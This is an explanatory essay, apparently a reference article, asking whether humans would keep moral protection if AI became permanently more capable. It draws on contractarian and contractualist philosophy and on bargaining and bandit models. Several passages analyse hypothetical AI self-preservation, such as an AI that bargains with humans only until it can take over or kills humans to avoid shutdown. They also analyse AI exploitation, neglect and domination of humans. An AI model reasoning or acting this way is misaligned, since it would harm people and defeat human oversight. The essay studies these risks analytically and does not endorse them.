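# Could Humans Stay Morally Protected if AI Became Permanently More Powerful?

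## What the question asks

People rely on several kinds of protection from those who could harm them. Courts punish theft, employers need workers, neighbours remember who cheated whom, and most people would not rob a stranger even if nobody would find out. Philosophers and AI researchers have asked which of these protections would survive the arrival of *superintelligence*, an AI system or group of systems far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. The *capability gap* is the difference between what AI systems and humans can do. The hard case is a permanent gap, one that nobody expects humans to close. Someone is a *morally protected party* if others treat that person's interests as limits on what they may do, even when they would gain by ignoring those interests. The question is whether humans would still be morally protected parties if the capability gap were permanent.

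The permanence of AI's advantage is an assumption here. People might enhance their own minds, or decide not to build such powerful systems at all. But a gap that closed after ten years would be a much easier problem, because the stronger side would have to take into account that the weaker side would regain power.

### Where the worry comes from

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) attributed the long trend towards equal rights to human social feeling and to the fact that people are all about equally intelligent. He thought intelligent machines could reverse that trend. He granted that Garry Kasparov plays better chess than almost anyone, but computers had already matched that skill, while the skills Kasparov shares with everybody were still far beyond them. Differences in intelligence among people therefore looked marginal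 compared with the difference machines could make.

Three years later Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, predicted that superintelligent minds with motives like ours would shut ordinary people out of important decisions, much as adults now shut out children. As legal precedents, he noted that many countries have a separate legal system for children, that animals have a very different legal status from people, and that in the early twentieth century several countries, including the United States, forcibly sterilised people with mental disabilities. His 2011 abstract *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence* adds a feedback loop in which wealth buys a bigger brain and the bigger brain earns more wealth, until the most intelligent speak languages that nobody else can learn.

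Hibbard was mainly afraid of other people, though. He expected politics to favour teaming superior AI with the rich and powerful, and he called that pairing the greatest AI threat. This differs from the worry that AI systems will act on their own goals, but it has much the same structure. The philosopher Aydin Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that if AI remains a tool, the stronger party is whoever controls it, and everyone else depends on how much those people care about them.

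The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans could come to depend on machines in the same way. The comparison concerns who decides and leaves open what they decide, since people have both cleared gorilla habitat and paid rangers to guard it. Bostrom also noted that humans, unlike gorillas, have the advantage of making the first move.

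Measurements from the autumn of 2026 give people reason to treat the gap as more than hypothetical. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that length doubled every four months in METR's original plot, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially in the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models did worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. METR also examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast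 since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR very tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI doing or assisting the research. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so outsiders cannot check much of this. Forecasters disagree about what such numbers imply. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply, and that the difference between forecast and practice is growing. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds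 another reason to extrapolate carefully, which is that AI systems went from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. None of this evidence settles whether a gap would last once it opened.

### The argument in steps

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways greater intelligence might lead an agent to treat people better. Treating people well might benefit the agent, a benevolent disposition might last, or the agent might value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each insufficient or unlikely unless designers worked to bring it about. The argument below develops the first case, in which the agent treats people well only if doing so benefits it. The writer Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports the core of this argument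 from a talk by Fox, which is that this kind of benevolence comes from other agents' capacity to monitor, punish and reward, and that humans may have no such capacity over a superintelligence.

1. Agents with different goals keep agreements because each can reward the others for keeping them and punish the others for breaking them.
2. Under a permanent capability gap, humans could neither reward nor punish AI systems enough to matter.
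3. Taking from humans would therefore carry no penalty, which makes it safe.
4. Taking from humans would yield land, energy, materials or labour that AI systems could use, which makes it convenient.
5. So AI systems of similar power might well keep a *peer agreement*, a set of rules of restraint that holds because each can help or harm the others, and that agreement would not protect humans.

David Hume and David Gauthier both held versions of the first step, and it matters a great deal whether they were describing why agents keep agreements or what agents owe each other. The step is also too narrow if care for humans, or a conviction that humans have equal moral standing, can restrain an agent that fears nothing. Fox used horses to show how little restraint people feel towards animals that cannot punish them. Cannon objected that the growing influence of the animal rights movement suggests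 otherwise, though his example requires some of the powerful to take the animals' side.

Step 2 is false as long as a stronger AI still wants what humans produce, so the serious test is an AI that no longer needs them. Even then, commitments that humans secured while they could still bargain might hold. The fact that humans cannot punish a stronger AI does not establish step 3's claim that nobody will. A law among AI systems might cover humans too, and an AI might hold back for fear of a still stronger agent that disapproves of how it treats the weak. Step 4 depends on the AI's goals, because an AI that cares about people counts their loss as its own. The conclusion in step 5 depends on all four earlier steps. How present AI systems treat people and each other is relevant to several of the steps, although those systems are not yet permanently more powerful than humans.

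Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, defend something close to the middle of this argument. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep a stable peace because each knows that attacking could lead to its own destruction. If one of them finds a way to destroy the other with high certainty, that reason for peace is gone. They add that an AI bent on preserving itself might strike a mutually beneficial deal with humans while it is still too weak to take over, but the deal would probably last only until it was strong enough. Good behaviour under such a deal is therefore weak evidence of how the AI would behave afterwards.

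### Alignment, leverage and bargaining

The steps conflate two reasons a strong party might leave something to a weak one. The strong party might care about the weak one, or the weak one might be able to give it an incentive to do so.

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's goals include what humans want or what is good for them. Suppose a system controls a reservoir, and some spare water would add 10 units to its own project or do 30 units of good for a nearby town. If its goals put weight *a* on the town's good and 1 − *a* on the project, it releases the water when 30*a* > 10(1 − *a*), which means when *a* is above one quarter. At *a* = 0 it keeps the water however thirsty the town gets. (The one quarter depends on the units chosen for the two goods, a caution Mohseni attaches to his own model as well.)

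*Leverage* is what a party can withhold from another, or the losses it can impose, if bargaining fails. The technicians who keep the reservoir's pumps running have leverage because they can stop work. Townspeople who could cut the power have it too, even if they contribute nothing. Leverage depends on the size of the loss relative to what the other side has. Losing 10 units to a strike takes away a fifth of the output of a system that makes 50, but only one five-thousandth of the output of a system that makes 50,000. So humans could lose leverage without becoming weaker than they are today.

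Bargaining theory also needs two benchmarks that are easy to confuse. The *disagreement point* is what each party ends up with if they reach no agreement. The *no-interaction baseline* is what each would have if the other did not exist. For example, a village takes 100 baskets of fish a year from a lake, which is its no-interaction baseline. A company then arrives with boats that can fish the lake without the village's consent. The disagreement point is now 130 baskets for the company and 40 for the village. Working together, they would catch 200, which is 30 more than without a deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers settle on the split that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. Here that means sharing the extra baskets equally, so the village gets 55 in total and the company 145.

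Both sides gain by signing, but the village is left with little more than half of what it had before the company came. A central point Mohseni makes about humans and AI is that a bargain can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to everyone, and still leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met. If the company instead had to leave the lake alone unless the village consented, the disagreement point would be 100 for the village and 0 for the company, and the same rule would give the village 150 baskets. The boats and the fish are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from what the company may do when talks fail.

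Step 1 is convincing because people who deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating without a court. Suppose two traders meet every week, and an honest deal is worth 3 to each. The only punishment for cheating is that the other trader refuses all further business, so a cheat gets 5 that week and 0 afterwards. Let *w* be the chance, each week, that there will be another week to trade in. If both traders stay honest, each can expect a total of 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − *w*). This is at least as much as the 5 from cheating when *w* is at least 0.4.

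If one trader grows strong enough to keep collecting *v* a week after the other walks away, by making the goods itself or taking them, cheating is worth 5 + *wv*/(1 − *w*). Honesty is then the better choice only if *w* is at least 2/(5 − *v*). This threshold rises to about 0.67 at *v* = 2 and to 1 at *v* = 3. No real relationship reaches a *w* of 1, so from that point the prospect of future dealing can't keep the stronger trader honest. The weaker trader can still refuse to deal, but refusing no longer hurts the stronger one. Other traders could restore the penalty by boycotting anyone who cheats her, which is why the way AI systems treat one another could matter so much to humans.

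### What "protected" can mean

In ordinary life, being protected usually involves four things, which a lodger's position can illustrate. The first is good treatment, which she gets if her landlord heats the room and leaves her in peace. The second is being owed that treatment, and he would still owe her the heat in a winter when he refused it. The third is being able to claim what he owes, which she can do if she has a lease and a working court that can hold him to it. The fourth is security, which she has only if all this would survive a change of mind on his part. If he also owns the court, she is not secure, however long he has been kind.

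Evidence about one of these is of little use in judging the others. If an AI model treats its users considerately, that is evidence of good treatment in fact, but much weaker evidence of what the same system would do with far more power or after further training. A sound philosophical proof that every human has equal dignity would establish what AI systems owe people, but it would not make any system meet that obligation. The five-step argument applies mostly to claims and security, because both need somebody able to enforce them, and it could succeed there even if humans continued to be treated very well.

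Children are owed a great deal but cannot enforce it themselves. They depend on some adults being able and willing to punish adults who wrong them. If AI became permanently more powerful than humans, humans would similarly need some AI systems to be able and willing to punish others that wronged them.

### Four bad outcomes

*Extermination* means that AI systems kill humans on purpose. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system determined to preserve itself might, for example, kill all humans so that nobody could ever switch it off. *Exploitation* means taking from or using a weaker party on terms it accepts or suffers only because it cannot resist. The village's contract is a mild example, even though the village signed it willingly.

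*Neglect* can harm humans without any plan to harm them. Bengio and colleagues point to the species that people are now driving to extinction without meaning to. AI systems could do the same to humans by outbidding them for farmland and electricity, even if they had no policy about humans.

In the remaining outcome, AI systems keep humans on terms the systems set. People might be healthy, entertained and richer than they are now, but the AI systems would decide how many people there are and what they may attempt. Mohseni compares this to domestication, with humans as the domesticated partner. Political philosophers would call it *domination*, which means being subject to another's unchecked power, even when that power is used kindly. This outcome is listed with extermination because people in that position would have good treatment but could count on nothing else on the lodger's list, though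 some readers will think it hardly belongs there.

The five steps lead most directly to exploitation and neglect. Extermination needs an added premise, such as that humans are still dangerous enough to be worth removing. A safeguard against one outcome can make another more likely. If humans stay useful, an AI has a reason to keep them alive but also to exploit them. An AI devoted to human welfare would not want to exploit anyone, but it might still decide that people are better off without a say.

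## Why agreements among equals can leave out the weak

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes built a theory of morality and government on the idea that people keep agreements because each can reward and punish the others. He argued that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by plotting in secret or joining forces with others in the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in intelligence than in strength. So even the strongest person has something to fear, and gains by accepting limits that others accept too.

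Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, calls this equality plainly false. Small children, people with severe impairments and people looking after babies depend on others for their basic needs, and the possibility of coalitions doesn't change that. Hobbes seems to have accepted some harsh consequences of his view. Eggers (2017) reports in *Applied ethics* that Hobbes left a mother free to feed her newborn or abandon it, and let the ruler decide whether a baby born with severe deformities counted as human. Hobbes also thought people were free to kill or subdue animals, and remarked that although a lion may be stronger than one man, men acting together are stronger than lions. For humans to count as a superintelligence's equals in Hobbes's sense, their plots and coalitions would have to work against it, and a permanent capability gap makes it doubtful that either would.

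### Hume's powerless creatures

A century later Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, asked what would follow if the equality failed. He held that justice, by which he mostly meant the rules of property and promises, exists only because it is useful, and he tested this by imagining circumstances in which the rules would lapse because they were no longer useful. Nobody would bother with property if nature supplied everything in unlimited amounts, or need promises if everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves. After a shipwreck, a survivor would commit no crime by seizing whatever would save him.

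Hume then imagined a species living among us that could reason but was too weak ever to resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought the "laws of humanity" would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing that we wanted. He wrote that "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". He thought society requires some degree of equality, so our relationship with them would be one of command and obedience.

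Hume's creatures could understand a contract and keep it. They lack only a way to make us regret breaking it, and humans would lack the same thing if AI became permanently more powerful. In terms of the lodger and her landlord, Hume thinks the stronger side owes the creatures good treatment, but they have no way to claim it and no security.

Property rights would be extremely useful to the weaker creatures, so when Hume calls such rights "totally useless" he must be counting only their usefulness to the stronger side, or to a society that the creatures don't belong to. This weakens his argument, because a reader who counts everyone's interests can agree that justice rests on usefulness and still conclude that the creatures should have rights.

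Hume thought people plainly stand in this position towards animals, but he was more guarded about human cases. The superiority of Europeans over Native Americans, he wrote, "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing", and Europeans then threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The word "tempted" suggests that he thought they had misjudged the gap. The example is also a problem for anyone relying on gentle usage, because the Europeans abandoned that too. Hume said that men in many countries had reduced women to something like slavery, and had the bodily force to keep them there if the men stayed united. But women could commonly break up the men's alliance by winning some of them over, and so gain a share in the rights of society. This requires some members of the stronger group to side with the weaker one.

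Hume also described how justice spreads. Families adopt rules first, then groups of families, then separate societies that trade with one another. The rules extend further as people find dealings with outsiders useful. This kind of moral progress could reverse. If an AI economy stopped gaining anything from dealing with humans, then on Hume's account the boundary of justice would shrink to exclude them.

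### Gauthier's bargain

*Contractarianism* is the view that moral rules are the ones self-interested agents would agree to for mutual advantage. The philosopher David Gauthier developed its most influential modern version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The agents in his version need not care about each other, and they know exactly how strong they are.

Gauthier first had to explain why such agents would keep their agreements. His earlier essay *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (Gauthier, 1979) quotes Hume's worry about a "sensible knave", who generally follows the rules but cheats whenever he can do so without much harm to the system. Hume confessed that he would find it hard to talk such a man out of cheating. Gauthier's answer in the book is *constrained maximization*. A constrained maximizer keeps agreements with others who are disposed to keep theirs, even when cheating would bring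 a greater benefit. People can partly tell who has this disposition, and they refuse to deal with anyone who lacks it, so having it is advantageous. Koons (1994) sets out two conditions for the argument. Everyone must be worse off if all act unjustly than if all act justly, and agents must be "translucent", meaning that each has a reasonably good chance of identifying what kind of agent another is.

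Suppose the two traders from earlier meet only once. An honest deal brings each of them 3, cheating brings 5, and a trader who looks like a cheat gets no deal and 0. If honest traders always recognise each other and detect a would-be cheat with probability *p*, the cheat gets 5(1 − *p*) on average, which is less than 3 when *p* is above 0.4. A superintelligence might hide its intentions well enough to keep *p* below 0.4. It might also be able to get some amount *v* without any deal. The threshold is then 2/(5 − *v*), the same formula as for repeated trade, and at *v* = 3 it has no reason to be honest even if detection is perfect.

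Gauthier then argued that rational bargainers would choose the agreement whose largest concession is as small as possible, a rule he called *minimax relative concession*. A party's concession is the share of its possible gain that it gives up. Its possible gain is the difference between its disagreement point and the most it could get without leaving any other party below its own disagreement point.

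For example, Ann and Ben can dig an irrigation ditch only if they work together. It will carry 90 hours of water a season. Ann's farm could use all 90 and Ben's could use at most 45, and with no agreement neither gets any. If they split the water equally, Ann gives up half her range and Ben gives up nothing. If Ann takes 70 and Ben 20, she gives up 22% and he gives up 56%. At 60 and 30 each gives up exactly a third, and no other division has a smaller largest concession. (Nash's rule, which divided the fish between the village and the company, would give them 45 hours each.)

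Now suppose Ann buys a machine and can dig the ditch alone. She gets 90 hours without an agreement, and 90 is also the most she could get with one. Her range has shrunk to a single value, and so has Ben's, because she no longer needs him for anything. He is left out of the bargain even though his field is as dry as before.

Gauthier accepted this result. In a line that Eggers quotes, he wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". The contract is hypothetical, so their inability to sign it isn't what excludes them. Eggers argues that power decides who is included. A party counts if it can do something that the others want to prevent or secure. Human reason and honesty would therefore not be enough to bring people into an agreement among superintelligent systems.

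In 2013 Gauthier gave up the idea of a bargain between maximizers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, his revised theory has the parties choose the outcome that makes the smallest proportionate gain from cooperation as large as possible. Ann and Ben would still divide the jointly dug ditch 60 to 30. But someone whose cooperation adds nothing has no potential gain, so the revision still excludes the people the original left out.

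### Would the proviso protect them?

Gauthier added a condition on the starting point for agreement. This proviso, as *Right Constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) quotes it from Gauthier's book, forbids making other people worse off "except where this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own position". Ann makes Ben worse off if he does worse than he would have done in her absence (the no-interaction baseline). If Ben has an old well, Ann may not seize it to improve her own lot, because he would have had it if she had never existed. But she may refuse him water from a ditch she dug alone, since that only fails to make him better off.

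Read literally, the exception leaves a large hole. If the fishing village had never existed, the company could have caught at least its 130 baskets. Leaving the village its old 100 would mean catching less than that, so the company could say that it takes the villagers' fish only to avoid becoming worse off. By the same reasoning the proviso would stop an AI from forcing humans to work for it, but perhaps not from taking land and sunlight that it could have used if there were no humans. (An AI that humans built wouldn't exist in their absence, which makes this baseline an odd one for it.)

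A more basic doubt is whether the proviso would bind a party that gains nothing from cooperation. Gauthier needs a starting point free of coercion because people are unlikely to comply willingly with a bargain made after someone has robbed them. This gives anyone who needs willing compliance a good reason to respect the proviso, but a superintelligence that didn't need such compliance could ignore the proviso without being irrational by Gauthier's standard.

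Gauthier recognized this problem in 1979. He imagined a planet with two islands. The Purple People have a prosperous and just society, while the Green People live in squalor and are close to collapse. The Greens cannot cross the ocean, the planet can't support everyone at the Purples' standard of living, and the Purples could wipe out the Greens without fear of significant retaliation. One Purple party, the Hobbists, proposes wiping out the Greens and taking their island. They argue that any bargain should start from the disagreement point, which is the outcome if no deal is made, and that the Purples' best action without a deal is to eliminate the Greens.

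Gauthier thought this would be wrong even if the Purples felt nothing for the Greens. He thought the Purples should either cooperate with the Greens on terms that start from what each people now has or leave them alone. But he saw "no defense against the Hobbist" without something like the proviso, and he placed the proviso outside the part of morality that he claimed to have derived from rational choice. His theory therefore protected the Greens only by relying on a moral premise that he hadn't derived from self-interest.

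### Outsiders with friends inside the agreement

Contractarians have looked for ways to include the weak. One is to let the parties to an agreement care about outsiders. Eggers traces this idea to the philosopher Grice, who argued in 1967 that although young children have too little bargaining power to gain rights of their own, many adults care about them and would insist on rules to protect them. In a later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Andrew Cohen, Bob will make a contract with Jane only if she accepts duties to his dog Rosko. Jane then owes those duties to the dog as well as to Bob.

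This protects Rosko only while Bob values his safety more than Jane values what she gives up by leaving him alone. If Bob values Rosko's safety at 4 and Jane gives up 1 by leaving the dog alone, both can gain from a deal. If she comes to want the ground under the kennel, so that she would give up 6, Bob can't offer her enough. Julia Tanner raises this kind of objection to Cohen, arguing that contractors might protect only the animals they like, and only when it doesn't conflict with their other interests. If some AI systems cared about humans and others didn't, the indifferent ones would demand more in return for leaving humans alone as the land and energy humans used became more valuable.

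The German philosopher Peter Stemmer doubts that private attachments can shape the rules, because he thinks the rules must serve interests that everybody shares. Eggers replies that people with different interests make deals all the time, as when one neighbour wants cherries and the other wants pears. He allows that a party with no special interests might be impossible to win over, since the others can offer it nothing that a basic agreement doesn't already provide. But the others can still outvote or overpower that party if they don't depend on it. So both the number of AI systems that cared about people and their power relative to the rest would matter.

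Shane Courtland, another contractarian, offers an argument that doesn't depend on affection. He argues that people need partners they can trust, and that someone who torments a cat looks like a bad partner. Strong agents therefore have a selfish reason to become agents who are decent to the weak. Eggers points out that this works only if cruelty to the weak is good evidence of treachery towards the strong. Courtland cites studies that link violence towards animals with violence towards people, but they are about human psychology. An AI system could mistreat humans but treat its peers scrupulously, and those peers might be able to check directly how it has treated them.

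Other contractarian replies appeal to changes of fortune. Gauthier worried about people who take out more than they put in, but he exempted the old because they had contributed through earlier work. Lawrence Becker proposes a social insurance scheme, which healthy people would join because they might become disabled. Humans could say that they too had contributed, by building the AI systems. But people who support the old mostly expect to be old one day, and people who buy disability insurance know that they might need it, while no AI system expects to become human.

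### Claims that do not depend on strength

The philosopher Allen Buchanan contrasted justice as reciprocity, which covers only those who can contribute, with subject-centred justice, which rests on what individuals are like in themselves. In a passage quoted by Schmidtz (2012), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, he objects that justice as reciprocity leaves no room to question whether a society chose its framework for cooperation fairly, although that choice settles who counts as a contributor. Someone in a wheelchair may be able to work in a building with a lift but not in one without. Likewise, if AI systems arranged an economy so that every transaction took a millisecond, that design would make humans useless, and a theory based only on contribution would take their uselessness as given.

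*Contractualism* is the view that moral rules are those no one could reasonably reject, whatever their bargaining power. It draws on Immanuel Kant's idea that we owe respect to persons as rational beings, and its best-known modern defenders are John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon. Rawls rejected bargaining as a source of justice. In Stark's example, Mary and Marty will share $100 if they can agree how to split it. Mary hardly cares whether she gets anything and Marty is desperate, so Mary can hold out for $75. Both gain, but on Rawls's view the split is unjust because it reflects Mary's power to walk away.

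Rawls instead asks what rules people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own talents or social position. Since any of them might turn out to be weak, they have reason to protect the weak. On Scanlon's view, which uses no veil, a rule that let the powerful take whatever they liked from the powerless would be wrong because the powerless could reasonably reject it. Hume's imaginary creatures can reason, so for a contractualist they have a full claim to justice, as would humans facing a superintelligence. Whether beings of higher moral status could outrank them is a separate dispute. Animals are harder to include. *Contractualism and Animals* treats rational agency as central to the theory and assumes, for simplicity, that no animal has it.

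Rawls also accepted Hume's condition that people must be roughly equal in ability for justice to apply. In his later work he replaced it with the assumption that all citizens can cooperate fully over a complete life. Critics took this to exclude people with severe disabilities. Stark reads Rawls more generously, as holding that everyone has a claim to justice but that reciprocity governs only relations between people who don't depend on others. Rawls's *difference principle*, which allows inequalities of wealth only if they do the most for those who have least, would then apply only to dividing what cooperators produce. Another principle of justice would have to determine what society owes to people who cannot cooperate.

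On this reading, humans who could no longer contribute to an AI economy would still have claims against it, but Rawls's theory wouldn't determine how large a share they could claim. They might have a right to food and safety but not to a growing part of the output. *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* gives reciprocity a different role. People have duties to share fairly because sharing makes them equals in one another's eyes, and these duties weaken when people who can reciprocate can't be relied on to do so. Humans who were unable to repay an AI would therefore keep their claim.

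### What a stronger agent would do

Contractualists can explain why a superintelligence would wrong people by taking from them, but they address their argument to an agent that already wants to be able to justify itself to others. A superintelligence would know that it was more powerful than people. If it wanted only to advance its own goals, it would have no reason to choose rules as though it didn't know this. Developers might train it to accept contractualist principles, but people's protection would then depend on that training.

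Contractarians start from self-interest because they want to persuade agents who care about nothing else. Their theory is therefore better suited to explaining why AI systems would keep agreements with one another. But it describes what agents have reason to do, and the powerful have often acted differently. Many people care for relatives who will never repay them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractarians should also call the exclusion of women and non-white people irrational, since both groups can benefit others and reciprocate. Yet Carole Pateman and Charles Mills argue that men and white people had real, if often unspoken, agreements among themselves to dominate those groups.

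If Pateman and Mills are right, an agreement among equals can help its members exploit outsiders, which is worse than merely failing to protect them. For example, AI systems that had agreed how to divide up the power stations could take them from humans without fighting one another.

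## When a stronger AI still wants what humans produce

An AI that had nothing to fear from people might still want them to keep working. They would then have some leverage, because they could produce less. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) uses a simple model to examine how far that leverage would protect them. The AI in his model gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc to make paperclips and must decide whether to buy the zinc from the people who own it or take it. Thompson works through four cases, each intended to be harder for people than the one before.

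### Punishment and flight

In the first case, people are still strong enough to punish theft, for instance by capping the AI's electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI does best if it steals and gets away with it, less well if it trades, and worst if it steals and is punished. It therefore trades whenever it expects punishment. But people will punish a theft only if they lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. If they lose 20 from a theft and would lose another 30 by punishing it, they let it go, and an AI that foresees this will steal. Thompson likens this to the crime that societies tolerate because eliminating it would cost too much. An AI might exploit that tolerance by stealing small amounts many times, although people who anticipated the pattern might punish an early theft as a warning.

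A permanent capability gap would probably make such punishment impossible. In the second case, no human government can punish the AI, but other AIs of equal strength control the neighbouring territories, and people can move some of their zinc production there. Between trading and taking everything, the local AI now has a third option that Thompson calls skimming, which is to take little enough that people prefer to stay. The encounter repeats indefinitely, and if the AI ever takes everything, people leave for good.

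Let *S* be what the AI gets in a period when it takes everything, and *T* what it gets when it takes only part. Once it has taken everything, it gets only *s* in each later period, because people have moved production elsewhere. It would get *E* from honest trade. Thompson assumes *S* > *T* > *s* > *E*. The AI's discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit received next period. A more patient AI has a δ closer to 1.

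Skimming for ever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), by the same sum as for the two traders who met every week. Taking everything is worth *S* now and *s* in every later period, or *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ) in total. So skimming is at least as good when

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ(*S* − *s*), which rearranges to Thompson's condition for restraint:

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

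Suppose *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10. If the AI takes everything, it gets 60 more today and 30 less in every later period. The condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI takes only part if δ is at least about 0.67. At δ = 0.9, taking only part is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 190. At δ = 0.5, taking only part is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 110, so the AI takes everything.

The same condition applied to the traders, with *S* = 5, *T* = 3 and *s* = *v*. But *T* was their profit from an honest deal, whereas here it is the proceeds of a moderate theft. Since Thompson assumes that the AI earns even less than *s* from honest trade, the AI never pays for anything in this case, however patient it is.

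Thompson takes the logic of exit from the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that towns compete for residents who can move to wherever the taxes and services suit them. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning (2024)* describes rivals acting more directly. As paperclip production began to threaten the environment, other agents, human or AI, would gain more and more from stopping it, until their combined interest outweighed the paperclip maker's. This would help people only where they and the rival AIs needed the same things. For example, AI systems might all want a stable electricity grid, but they don't need breathable air.

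### A single ruler

In the third case people cannot leave, perhaps because one AI far outclasses its rivals or because the AIs collude. The AI can trade, take everything, or levy a tax that leaves people a reason to go on producing. The condition for restraint is the same as before, but this time *s* is low because people who have lost everything no longer bother to make much zinc. People have no moves in this version of the game, so their safety depends entirely on the AI's interest in what they will produce later.

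The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, whose *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) compared roving bandits, who rob a place and move on, with stationary bandits, who settle and tax it. In 1920s China, most people in the territory of the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred his heavy taxes to the raids of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Olson explained that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in his territory because he receives a share of whatever it produces.

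Olson also saw that such a ruler will raise taxes until any further increase would reduce his revenue. Suppose a town would make 100 tonnes of zinc a year untaxed, and one tonne less for each percentage point of tax. A 50% tax brings the ruler 25 tonnes, while 40% and 60% each bring him 24. A perfectly patient ruler would choose 50%, leaving the town with 25 tonnes instead of the 100 it would have had without the tax.

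Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. But Olson pointed out that a ruler who expects a short reign gains more by seizing any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield before he loses power. An AI that cared equally about every future period, but saw a 40% chance in each one of losing its territory to a newer system, would act as though δ were 0.6, and with the numbers above it would take everything. So would an AI that could invest what it took at a return of more than 50% per period, because one unit next period would then be worth less than 0.67 today. Rapid AI progress could create both the risk of replacement and the high returns.

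In Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen presented Thompson's paper as a contribution to a literature and cautioned against treating any one paper as the final word. He had long doubted Olson's part of the argument. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), he objected that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximizer, and cited Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who cast doubt on that assumption. Thompson could answer that an AI would economise more consistently than any dictator, whatever its goal, but that goal might be something it valued more than zinc, such as making sure nobody could ever switch it off.

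### Payment in advance

In the fourth case, the AI has only one chance to take from people. This might happen if many AIs each had weak control over the same people, so that none could count on taking from them later. The AI then has no future takings to gain by holding back, so one might expect it to take everything.

However, people move first in this game, because they decide how much to produce. If they make a large surplus, the AI takes it. If they make only enough to live on, there is hardly anything to steal, so the AI can either go elsewhere or pay them in advance to make more zinc. Once it has paid, they do better to deliver the zinc, because otherwise the AI would come back and take what little they had.

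Let *E* again be what the AI gains from trade, *I* what it gains by ignoring people and going elsewhere, and β its discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery. In this case, Thompson assumes that the AI gains more from trade than from going elsewhere, and more from going elsewhere than from robbing people who have almost nothing. The AI pays in advance if β*E* ≥ *I*. For example, if *E* = 50 and *I* = 30, it pays in advance when β is at least 0.6. A less patient AI leaves people alone, and they live at subsistence level.

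Thompson adapted this case from the economist Peter Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), which uses the reports of about 20 European travellers to study west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Armed caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, came to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber from villages that could neither outfight them nor move away. Leeson argues that villagers used credit to make trade more profitable for the caravans than plunder.

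Thompson says that people do worse in this case than under a single ruler, but by his own payoffs they seem to do better. Under the single ruler they pay tax forever, whereas an AI patient enough to buy on credit gives them the highest payoff they can get in the game. We can't rely on that result, because it assumes that the AI wants only things people have yet to make. It might also want the village's land, the ore under it or the villagers themselves, all of which already exist. One of Leeson's travellers described caravans that looted the surrounding country for food and slaves. A village could keep its stock of rubber low, but it couldn't protect its people from capture in the same way. An AI that could force people to work also wouldn't need to pay them in advance.

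### An AI that cannot control its own agents

In the last three cases, Thompson's AI is already strong enough to rob people. The economist Joshua Gans asked in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) whether an AI would choose to become that strong. His paperclip AI begins unable to take anything from anyone. He assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, so to become powerful it would have to switch on an AI whose goal was to accumulate power. That second AI would be stronger than the first and would keep all the resources, leaving the first with no paperclips, so the first AI never switches it on. It will switch on a research AI that looks for better ways to make paperclips, because that AI couldn't take anything from it. If Gans is right, the paperclip AI would get its resources only by voluntary trade, and people would be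 no worse off because it exists.

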